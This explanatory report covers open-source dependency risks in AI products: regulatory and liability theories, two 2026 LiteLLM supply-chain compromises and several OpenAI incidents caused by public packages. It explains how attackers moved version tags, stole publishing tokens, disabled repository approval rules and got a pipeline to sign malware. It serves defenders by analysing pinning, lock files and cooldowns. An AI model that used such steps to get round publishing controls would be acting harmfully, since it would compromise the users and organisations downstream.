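# Open-source AI libraries and developers' loss of control over the components of deployed systems

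## How AI systems are assembled from public code

An open-source library is reusable code that its authors publish under a licence letting anyone use, change and redistribute it. Programmers use libraries to avoid rewriting common functions, such as reading PDF files or doing the arithmetic inside a neural network. Companies that make AI products take much of their code from such libraries, often including the code that trains or runs the model, and write the rest themselves. The system developer is the person or company that assembles the parts and deploys the finished product, even if others wrote the parts. A library's authors usually have no contract with the system developer and often do not know the product exists.

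Anyone may suggest a change to an open-source library, but only its maintainers can accept changes and publish new versions. They commonly do this on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Some maintainers are volunteers, and others are paid by technology companies. Busy libraries change constantly. vLLM, a library that runs language models and serves their answers to users, received 1,918 commits (recorded changes to the code) in June 2026, or about 64 a day, as Luu reported in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (2026). Users install it more than 5.6 million times a month. Version 2.14 of PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, added 2,995 commits from 487 contributors to version 2.13 (PyTorch, 2026). Few of the companies that use either library could read changes at that rate.

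### What one install command brings in

System developers usually list the libraries they want in a short text file and run an install command. The installer downloads those libraries from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each library comes with its own list of dependencies, the components it needs to run. The installer downloads those too, then their dependencies, and continues until nothing is missing. A dependency that is installed only because another dependency needs it is called a transitive dependency.

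Suppose that a small company builds a chatbot to answer customers' questions from its product manuals. The developer selects vLLM to run the model and four other libraries to read the manuals, search them, display the web page and record errors. If each of these five libraries needs six more, and each of those thirty needs another two, the install command downloads 5 + 30 + 60 = 95 libraries. These numbers are invented, and the real total could be lower because libraries share many dependencies, or higher because dependency chains can run deeper. The developer chose five libraries and accepted ninety more without looking at them. If four people could change each library, and nobody maintained more than one, 380 strangers could change the code the chatbot runs.

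Updating one library can require new versions of others. Version 0.20.0 of vLLM moved to PyTorch 2.11, and the maintainers warned in the release notes that this was a "breaking change", one that may stop existing set-ups from working. The same release moved to version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model designs. A chatbot developer who installs vLLM therefore also gets PyTorch and Transformers, in versions that someone else chose.

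Dependency lists often accept a range of versions, so the same command may install different code on different days. Developers can prevent this by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency. Pins are of little use unless they also cover transitive dependencies, the packages that the listed dependencies themselves require. Pinning keeps out new fixes as well as sabotaged releases, and the postponed changes accumulate. At Apache Beam, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data, an automated update service proposed changing the version number of vLLM from 0.10.1.1 to 0.20.0. The newer release alone contained 752 commits from 320 contributors, 123 of them new to the project, and the update also included the changes from the releases in between.

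A developer who dislikes where a library is going can instead fork it, which means copying the code and developing the copy independently. The licence already permits this, so the developer does not need the original author's consent. Whoever owns the fork controls its code but must then find and fix its faults without relying on the original maintainers, which is a fair amount of work for one library and hardly practical for ninety-five.

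Developers therefore lose control in two separate ways. A system developer cannot control the changes that people upstream make to a component. The developer can delay a change by pinning a version, or refuse it by forking the library, but has no authority over what a stranger writes next. The library's author, in turn, cannot control what people downstream build with it. Someone who writes code to sort family photographs by face may later find it in a surveillance product, which the licence also allows. The author can stop maintaining the library, or even withdraw it from the registry, but the copies already in circulation will go on working. The right to fork lets system developers refuse upstream changes, but it is also one reason the author has no say over downstream use.

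### Why this makes AI hard to regulate

This way of building software is central to the American lawyer Matthew Scherer's argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that governments might find AI harder to manage than the major public dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology, industrial pollution and mass-produced goods. Those dangers required expensive facilities and on-site workers, so regulators could easily find out who was creating a risk and where. Scherer argued that four features of AI research and development remove that advantage.

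Discreetness means that people can do the work with little visible equipment, even in a garage or the lobby of a train station. Diffuseness means that the people working on a single component may live far apart and need not belong to the same organisation, or to any. Discreteness, spelled differently, means that different people may design a system's separate components in different places and years without consciously coordinating. Opacity means that a system's inner workings may stay secret and resist reverse engineering, so both consumers and the firms further down the chain may miss a defect.

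Scherer's evidence for diffuseness is a footnote about scikit-learn, an open-source library of machine-learning methods. On 2 April 2015, nine GitHub users made nineteen modifications to it. According to their profile pages, two were in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India, while two gave no location (the list accounts for only eight of the nine). By 18 April, the library's users had made more than 18,000 modifications in all. Scherer writes as though any GitHub user could alter scikit-learn directly, but an outsider's edit needs a maintainer's approval. The maintainers, however, had no duty to consult the companies whose products would run the modified code. Nineteen changes in a day is now a low number compared with vLLM's sixty-four.

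An AI program may draw on several such libraries, each with its own group of authors, and a contributor to one of them often cannot know who will use it. Scherer extends the point to commercial off-the-shelf components, most of them proprietary, and expects cost to push developers towards ready-made parts of both kinds. His remarks on opacity apply best to the proprietary parts. Anyone can read the code of a public library, but it is hard to find someone with the time to read the code of ninety-five.

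Assembling AI systems from public code may make it harder to regulate their development in advance and to compensate the people they injure. A regulator may face participants in several countries with no legal relationship to one another, so rules for one country's citizens barely affect the project. Large firms are easier to find, but AI work needs so little physical infrastructure that they could move it abroad. After an accident, the injured person has to identify the most responsible party among many individuals and firms. Some of them may have designed their component years before anyone conceived of the system that did the harm, and courts may hesitate to find that they could have foreseen it. Courts may also hesitate to blame the end user, who could not see inside the system. Even if foreseeability were no obstacle, it would be hard to divide liability among so many possible defendants.

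Scherer thought regulation could still work. He responded to the problem of discreteness by pointing out that car makers have long used components from many companies, and that courts long ago developed rules for apportioning liability when several defective parts cause harm together. Legislatures could address opacity by requiring companies to publish the code and specifications of the AI systems they sell, or by rewarding openness through taxes and limits on liability. Discreetness and diffuseness looked harder to deal with, and his answer relied on a forecast. Individuals can build AI on a personal computer, but large organisations have more money, staff and computing power. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, one of more than a dozen such acquisitions in two years. If the trend continued, the most significant advances would come from firms that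 regulators and courts could readily identify.

Differences between car-part suppliers and open-source contributors weaken the comparison with cars. A company that makes brakes sells them to the car maker under a contract, and has premises and usually insurance, so a court dividing the damages has defendants who can appear and pay. The scikit-learn contributor with no stated location has sold nothing. Scherer partly concedes this difference in a later footnote, declining to treat the makers of an AI system as a "common enterprise" because some component designers may have no organisational relationship with one another.

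His forecast about large firms has held up better, since the best-known AI systems of 2026 come from companies that any regulator can find. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies agreed that big corporations are easier to regulate under existing institutions, though it cited their lobbying power as a drawback. It ranked diffuseness and opacity as the most serious of the four problems, diffuseness because it requires global coordination, which has not gone well on climate change. Large firms also build on public libraries, however, so a regulator who knows which firm deployed a chatbot can hold that firm responsible but still doesn't know who wrote the chatbot's other ninety-odd components.

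Under Scherer's proposal, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the companies behind an uncertified one would be liable without proof of fault. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any entity in the chain of development, distribution, sale or operation, and that entity would have to pursue the others for their shares. This would largely spare victims from having to trace who was responsible, but the defendant would then have to do so and might find only a username for some contributors. The proposal refers to "companies" in one place and "any entity" in the chain in another, so it is unclear whether an unpaid contributor could be sued for the full amount.

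Certification is also awkward to apply to public code. Under one suggested rule, a manufacturer would lose its protection if it sold a system to a distributor without a licence forbidding modification, but open-source libraries by definition permit modification. Scherer expected disputes over whether a product still matched its certified version, and wanted courts to settle them in a pretrial hearing. He also wanted a faster procedure for certifying new versions. Where a system's dependencies change dozens of times a day, either that procedure would have to be very fast or developers would have to pin every dependency between certifications, including versions with known flaws.

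The same article uses "loss of control" in a different sense. Scherer calls it a loss of local control when the people legally responsible for an AI system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control when no human can. Both concern how a running system behaves, whereas the losses described above concern what a system consists of and where its parts end up. For example, a chatbot may follow all of its operator's instructions while running code that a stranger has altered. The two ideas overlap because Scherer lists a security breach among the ways to lose control of a system, and a sabotaged library can cause one.

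### Many hands and open robots

The worry that nobody will answer for a joint product is older than AI libraries. The phrase "the problem of many hands" dates at least to 1980, when Dennis Thompson used it in an article on the moral responsibility of public officials, according to the bibliography of an online text, *The Problem of Many Hands*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase to software in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She wrote that after a mishap with many contributors, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most conspicuous causes are often not where the decisions were made. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her analysis at four levels, all of which can operate at once. First, no one person in a company makes all the development decisions. Second, scattered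 groups of engineers write different modules, and the whole often depends on outside software, which today may mean open-source libraries. Third, the finished system interacts with other systems that may be unreliable. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or where hardware and code meet.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes harms harder to trace, because its toolkits contain trained models as well as ordinary code. A large company may train and release a general-purpose model, which a smaller company then adapts to a specific use that the first never examined. If harm follows, the first company may have failed to state the limits of appropriate use, or the second may have failed to check them. Many people also contribute to the trained model itself, so the same difficulty arises within a single component. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a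 technical challenge that people can address.

They may well be right about that, but their own account of accountability requires more than tracing. It draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that an accountable actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can judge it. An engineer inside a company answers to an employer, and the company answers to customers and courts. A contributor to a public code library ordinarily has no comparable obligation to the people who use a product three steps downstream. A perfect list of components would identify the contributor, at least by username, but it would not create that obligation.

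Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, considered the legal position of a company whose product others build on. A closed robot, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, has a set function and runs only its maker's software. An open robot has no set function, accepts other people's programs and lets its owner add or replace hardware. Calo expected open robots to improve faster, as open personal computers had, but feared that lawsuits would deter companies from making them. If a closed robot injures someone, the court's task is fairly simple because one company supplied both the hardware and the software. The maker of an open robot cannot foresee everything that others will add to it. It also cannot easily plead misuse or modification, since it sold the robot for no particular use and meant people to modify it. The cause of an injury is also hard to find, and harder still with open-source software, "since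 no single author is responsible".

Calo proposed a selective immunity for manufacturers of open robots. Injured people could not sue the manufacturer over the use the owner chose, the third-party software the owner ran or the hardware the owner changed, but they could still sue over negligent design of the robot itself. For example, if somebody else's gardening program made the robot break a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer. Calo compared this with the protection American law gives websites for what their users post, and suggested insurance for robot owners so that victims would still be compensated.

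Calo doubted that the makers of robot software should have the same immunity as the makers of open robots, partly because a program usually has a particular purpose, so its developer can better anticipate how people will use it. That reasoning is plausible for a gardening program but much less so for general-purpose libraries such as scikit-learn or PyTorch, whose developers know about as little of the eventual product as the maker of an open robot does. If such a library is therefore more like an open robot, the two proposals would affect a company that publishes one in opposite ways. Under Scherer's scheme, the company might have to pay all of a victim's damages because an uncertified downstream product contained its code. An immunity modelled on Calo's would leave it liable only for faults in the library itself.

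## LiteLLM: one library compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects programs to language models from many companies. Each provider has its own format for requests and replies, so moving a chatbot from one provider's model to another's normally means rewriting part of it. LiteLLM translates between the formats, so developers can write every request in OpenAI's format and send it to more than a hundred models, according to the library's documentation. The company that maintains the library, also called LiteLLM, sells an enterprise edition.

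Many organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes requests from all their programs to AI providers and tracks spending. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, a study for the cloud security company Wiz, called it the most popular open-source gateway for language models. For each provider, the gateway needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. It stores these keys together in a database, so anyone who breaks into the server can use every AI account behind it, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the October attack. Shriki scanned about 3,000 gateways open to the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all.

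### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks software for known security flaws. On 19 March 2026 they changed the version labels in a public Trivy repository to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Anyone who requested Trivy by one of those labels then got the attackers' code.

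LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated steps that build a new version and publish it, ran Trivy as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explained on the company's behalf in *Security Townhall Updates* that it had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the pipeline picked up the malicious release automatically. Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, where the company also kept its credentials for publishing to PyPI. The scanner only needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it could also read those credentials, which stayed valid until someone cancelled them.

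At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used what they had stolen to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and soon afterwards they uploaded 1.82.8 the same way. They did not change the main source code on GitHub, so a developer who read all of it would have found nothing wrong. The installer fetches packages from PyPI and does not compare them with the code on GitHub.

The malicious versions searched the user's machine for database passwords, cloud credentials and the keys programmers use to log in to other computers. They sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

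That file exposed the attack by launching a second Python process, which ran the file again and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. A user named McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the findings, and the news spread within the hour. Snyk describes the runaway copying as a mistake by the attackers. Without it, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

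Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received the malicious code. So could people who had never asked for LiteLLM, because some frameworks for building AI agents install it as a transitive dependency. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs to run, were not affected. The company had pinned the dependencies in that image, so it didn't pick up the malicious packages on PyPI. But the company had not pinned Trivy, and was compromised in the same way as many of its users.

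According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the March attackers inserted malware into packages that people already used, then searched the infected machines for credentials that would let them publish more packages. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. The stolen Trivy credentials also led to a malicious release of another library, telnyx, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

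### How many installs, and how many victims

According to PyPI's staff, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A user first reported the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, which stopped further downloads. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

The company said in its notices that the packages were live for "about 40 minutes". PyPI's figure is more believable, because PyPI runs the servers and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far above LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700.

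PyPI also used the download count to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which PyPI puts at about 1,700 installs a minute. During the attack, there were 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. That is 46% of the normal rate, or roughly 40% to 50% across the weekly range. PyPI concluded that this share of installs fetched the latest version automatically, while the rest asked for an older one.

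The estimate assumes an average download rate for the week, but the attack happened on a Tuesday during European office hours. The normal rate may well have been higher then, which would make the unpinned share lower. Some of the downloads may also have come from security researchers or from services that copy everything on PyPI. Even if the true share was only 30%, a stranger with the publishing token could have put code on hundreds of machines a minute.

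Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, since one company's automated tests may reinstall the same library dozens of times a day. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* went further and described the data as leaked online.

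The figure for organisations fits PyPI's count of about 119,000 downloads, or around 48 per organisation. The figure for pipelines is harder to accept, because hundreds of thousands of pipelines would ordinarily need at least one download each. Companies that keep their own copies of packages could account for some of the difference. The pipeline figure may also include pipelines that never installed LiteLLM but whose credentials were stored on an infected machine.

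### October: the project's own pipeline

After the March attack, the company cancelled its old credentials and rebuilt the pipeline. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia wrote that security scans now ran in an isolated environment and that testing and publishing took place in separate repositories, which would make it harder for a compromised scanner to reach anything valuable. The company also began signing its Docker images so that users could check where an image came from.

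The company adopted Trusted Publishing for PyPI. The maintainers tell PyPI in advance which automated workflow may publish their library, and PyPI gives that workflow a credential that expires shortly afterwards. With Trusted Publishing, attackers can no longer steal a credential that works until someone cancels it, as they did in March.

The October attacker got in through a key that the company had published by accident. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the mistake to 27 May, when the company put a configuration file in one of its public repositories. The file contained the master key to an experimental system that ran AI agents and let them propose code changes on GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

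On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. An agent that proposes code changes needs little authority, but this token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub did not require a second proof of identity to use it. The attacker then ran automated jobs in the company's repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who were maintainers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these jobs from eleven days before the malicious release.

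The attacker still had to publish a release. They first proposed a change to the repository that controls publishing. The change would have made that repository take LiteLLM's code from a malicious copy. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

Publishing normally also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this requirement because it was publishing fixes more often than usual. It let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

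In its first notice, the company said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's later account suggests that these controls were less independent. They concede that the owner's token would have been enough to also remove the office-device requirement, had that requirement still been in force. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to avoid drawing attention in the logs.

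At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI package frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the people with access were asleep.

The official Docker image had protected users in March, but this time the pipeline produced malicious images too. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them. An operator who had chosen "main-stable" for safety could have received the malware. It stole much the same data as in March, as well as passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

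Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. By 26 October, when Martin's article appeared, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police had charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group investigators linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

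The download rate in October was about 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March. More users may have begun to pin their versions, but the evidence for that is weak because LiteLLM's normal install rate may have changed over the seven months, and Wiz may count downloads differently from PyPI.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file by running a calculation on it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer had the secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. It doesn't show that the code is safe or that the key's rightful owner signed it.

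Dholakia and Jaff had hoped that signing would protect users even if somebody published a malicious release with stolen credentials. That hope was reasonable for an attack like the one in March, when the attackers uploaded their packages from outside the pipeline and so could not have produced a valid pipeline signature. A user who checked for one would have been warned. In October the pipeline itself signed the malicious version, so the check would have passed.

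Trusted Publishing has the same weakness. It confirms that a release came from the workflow the maintainers chose, and PyPI can attach a signed statement saying so. This helps users spot releases that came from elsewhere, but the October release came from the chosen workflow. PyPI recommends that projects also require a person to review each release before it goes out. LiteLLM had such a rule, but the attacker could approve the release as one of the company's engineers.

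The company replaced its signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key on 15 November, so there is no longer a key to steal. Each release now comes with a certificate that names the workflow that built it. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the command that checks whether the certificate names the release workflow in the company's publishing repository. But the attacker altered that repository in October, so malicious images made in the same way would probably still pass this check.

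A fuller provenance record might do better. After March, Dholakia had planned to add a verifiable record of how each release was built. If that record named the repository that supplied the code, users who checked it before installing version 1.107.0 in October could have seen that the code came from the wrong place. An attacker with the owner's token could also have put the malicious code into the genuine repository. The record would then have been accurate but would not have warned users, although the malicious code would have been where people could find it.

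### Pinning, waiting and urgent fixes

Developers who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM and did not upgrade during those few hours were safe both times. PyPI advises developers to use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package an application installs, including indirect dependencies. The lock file also records a fingerprint of each package file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces a file but keeps the version number, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installer refuses the package, whereas a plain list of versions doesn't protect against this.

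The same precaution applies to the tools in a release pipeline. The March attackers had moved Trivy's version labels, so a project that pinned one of those labels would still have received the malicious code. PyPI therefore recommends pinning a specific commit's identifier, which nobody can reassign. The Docker label "main-stable" could also be moved, since it pointed to whichever image the company had most recently declared stable.

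The risk depends heavily on how often a developer installs new versions. LiteLLM's malicious packages were on PyPI for about four and a quarter hours in 2026, across the two attacks. Someone who updated the library by hand once a month, at random times, had roughly a 0.6% chance of installing a malicious version. An automated pipeline that fetched the newest version every hour was certain to install one in each attack.

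PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", in which the developer sets the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This gives researchers time to find malware and PyPI time to remove it. Even a one-day wait would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM packages.

Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else finds the malware first. In March that person was McMahon, an ordinary user whose computer had crashed. If everyone had waited three days, McMahon would not have installed the package that morning, and the attackers' mistake would have gone unseen until the wait ended. PyPI does have researchers who scan new packages without installing them in real products, so people who wait don't rely entirely on other users installing first. But waiting would be a weaker defence against malicious code that scanners miss and that doesn't crash anything.

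The greater drawback is that security fixes arrive later. On 15 October, six days before the malicious release, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) relayed advice to patch the library immediately. Operators who did so and then pinned the patched version were protected from both the flaws and the October malware, but those who patched by setting their systems to always fetch the newest release would have received the malware.

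PyPI's answer is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, do this by default. The exemption works well when the maintainers have published an advisory, a public notice that identifies the flaw and the version that repairs it. If the fix appears before the advisory, the service may treat it as an ordinary update and hold it back.

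Attackers may also act before the advisory is published. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) says that anyone can now give an AI model the difference between two releases and ask which flaw the newer one fixes. It assumes that attacks begin as soon as a fix is public. If that is right, waiting three days to install the fix leaves a gateway exposed for three days after attackers could have learned how to enter it.

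A waiting period also gives little protection against ordinary mistakes, which can take longer to come to light than malware. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, a faulty release in July disrupted a cost-saving feature for users of Anthropic's coding assistant on Amazon's cloud. The assistant kept giving correct answers, but some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The problem began on 4 July, and LiteLLM didn't fix it until 10 July, so a developer who waited three days before installing new releases could have installed the faulty version halfway through that period. In September, a one-line change helped to cause an outage at one customer, where a single process used 61 gigabytes of memory. LiteLLM had already written the fix but had not added it to the version it labelled stable.

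For most developers, using a lock file and waiting a few days before installing new releases still seem worthwhile, provided that someone reads the security notices and can override the wait. The override matters most for a gateway reachable from the internet, where attackers may exploit a known flaw within hours. Updates to a library that runs only on a programmer's own machine can usually wait. Sometimes a developer can also avoid the dependency altogether. When attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because its programmers had written their own code to contact Mistral's service and had never installed the package.

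### Fixes for paying customers first

The company responded to the speed of attacks by giving some users the fixes early. On 6 October it finished repairing a critical flaw that let an outsider take over a gateway and, in some configurations, run any program on the server. The flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence. The company published the repaired versions in a new private package registry, gave enterprise customers passwords for it and withheld the repair from the public versions until 27 October.

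Jensen and colleagues judged the trial a success, since customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed. But the embargo lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every affected customer had heard about the fix and installed it. Staff also spent most of three weeks building, testing and publishing every release twice, when the company was already issuing many more fixes for older versions.

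The October attack happened during those three weeks. Jensen and Wang attribute the relaxed approval rule to the push for more frequent releases, and neither blames the private registry. But the registry had added to the release staff's workload in the same month that the company removed a safeguard to speed up their work. Customers who ran the private enterprise release did not receive the October malware.

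The private registry is now permanent, and the company sends fixes for the most severe flaws there first. All fixes still become public eventually. In the October trial, users of the free version lost nothing by waiting because the flaw did not affect them, but the permanent arrangement is not limited to such flaws. If a severe flaw also affects the free version, its users will keep running vulnerable code for days or weeks while the company and its paying customers know about it. Free users will not know to shut down the affected feature or disconnect the server as a precaution.

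The company can reply that early publication would have done little for free users. If attackers can work out a flaw from its fix within hours, free users who take days to upgrade are exposed either way, and an embargo at least protects paying customers. This argument depends on the fix staying secret. Every customer with access to the private registry can compare the fixed version with the public one, as an attacker would, and the more customers there are, the more likely it is that one leaks the difference or has its password stolen. Free users would then face an attack before they can get the fix. If the embargo ends as planned, they still have to upgrade as quickly as they would have after early publication.

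In October the company said it was considering how to include users of the free version. Including all of them would defeat the purpose because attackers could register too, so the company would need a way to decide which users to trust. The security firm Trail of Bits has since examined LiteLLM's code in a programme run with OpenAI. The company behind LiteLLM expects to release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks, with those for the most severe flaws going to the private registry first.

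## ChatGPT: three incidents that began in public packages

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has far more money and security staff than most of LiteLLM's users, but faults in public packages have affected it three times. In March 2023 a flaw in a database library exposed some users' data, and in March and May 2026 sabotaged packages ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI had not written the faulty code and could not have stopped strangers from publishing it, but it decided which versions to install, what the installed code could reach and how fast to roll out protections. Any judgement of OpenAI's role has to separate those choices from the upstream faults.

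### March 2023: other people's chat titles

On Monday 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published later that week, traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source Python library. OpenAI's servers used the library to connect to Redis, a program that stores frequently needed data so that a server doesn't have to query the main database for every request.

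Redis-py keeps a pool of open connections to Redis and reuses them. Suppose Ana opens ChatGPT and the server requests her chat titles from Redis. The server then cancels the request, perhaps because she has closed the page, but Redis has already received it and sends the titles anyway. Redis-py returns the connection to the pool with Ana's titles still unread. When Ben's request uses the same connection, the server reads the first unread reply, which contains Ana's titles. Ben's reply may then go to the next user whose request uses the connection. The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-28858*, describes such replies as arriving "in an off-by-one manner".

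Most of these mix-ups only produced an error message, because the leftover data was the wrong type. But if Ben had also asked for chat titles, Ana's titles looked like a valid answer.

The flaw might have affected ChatGPT before 20 March, though OpenAI confirmed no earlier cases. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests. Each cancellation could misdirect a reply, so the change made a rare fault frequent, although OpenAI had not created the underlying bug.

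Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger, since another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours. South Korea's data protection regulator gave the same nine-hour window and counted 687 Korean users among those exposed, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*.

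A public bug report from December 2022, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, had already described a fault of the same kind in redis-py. But to find it in time, OpenAI's engineers would have had to follow the open bug reports of every library they used, which is a lot to ask even of a rich company. Pinning the library's version would not have helped either, because the flaw was old and was not introduced by a new release.

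Adding a check to its own code would have been more realistic for OpenAI than finding the bug in redis-py. After the incident, OpenAI added a check that data from Redis belonged to the user who had requested it. This check works whichever component mixes up the replies, and developers can write it without knowing about redis-py's faults. For a service that caches personal data about paying customers, omitting the check was a bigger lapse than missing the bug.

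The check soon proved useful, because the first public repair of redis-py was incomplete. OpenAI had sent the maintainers a patch, and they quickly released new versions, but these fixed only commands sent in batches. *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* (drago-balto) reported that single commands could still return the wrong data, and included a short program that demonstrated the fault. The maintainers then issued further fixes, but anyone who had installed only the first repaired version was still exposed.

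OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates the first flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The score describes the library in general, so it doesn't account for one company using the library to access customers' billing details. A developer who installed updates in order of severity would have left this fix until near the end.

The penalties that followed concerned OpenAI's own conduct. South Korea's regulator fined it 3.6 million won, about $3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance*. Italy's data protection authority found that the leak had affected 440 Italian users. It fined OpenAI €15 million, including €320,000 for failing to notify it of the leak, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million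 fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). Most of the rest was for other matters, such as OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data.

A court in Rome annulled the whole Italian order in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that the Italian authority should have passed the case to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish establishment while the case was pending. It did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak. Still, neither regulator's reporting charge depended on who had written redis-py, and a company can report what a library's bug did even if it cannot prevent the bug.

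### March 2026: the workflow that signed Mac apps

Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The attackers, whom security experts have linked to North Korea, spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) reproduced on a public security mailing list, they posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. Installing the supposed update gave the attackers control of the machine.

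They used the maintainer's npm account to publish the first malicious version of Axios, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. When users reported the malware, the attackers used the same account to delete the reports. Another member of the project alerted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

In that time, one of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran version 1.14.1. The workflow was part of the process for signing OpenAI's Mac applications, including the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to two configuration errors. The workflow requested a component by a floating tag, a movable label like Trivy's, instead of by a fixed commit identifier. It also had no minimum age for new packages, the waiting period that PyPI recommended after the LiteLLM attack a week earlier.

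The missing waiting period probably mattered more. A fixed identifier keeps the component itself from changing, but a component that installs packages as it runs may still fetch the newest version of Axios. A one-day wait would have blocked version 1.14.1 however the workflow requested it. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) also concluded that a waiting period could have prevented the incident at OpenAI. It appeared in Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a JavaScript developer whom the same attackers had approached. Lock files would have worked too. SANS, a security training organisation, found that companies were protected if their lock files specified an earlier version of Axios.

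The newsletter also proposed that the most popular packages require a second maintainer to approve each release. That would have made it harder to attack Axios through one person's computer, although the October attacker got round a similar rule at LiteLLM by using two stolen tokens. OpenAI could not impose the rule on Axios, but it could set a waiting period in its own workflow in a few minutes.

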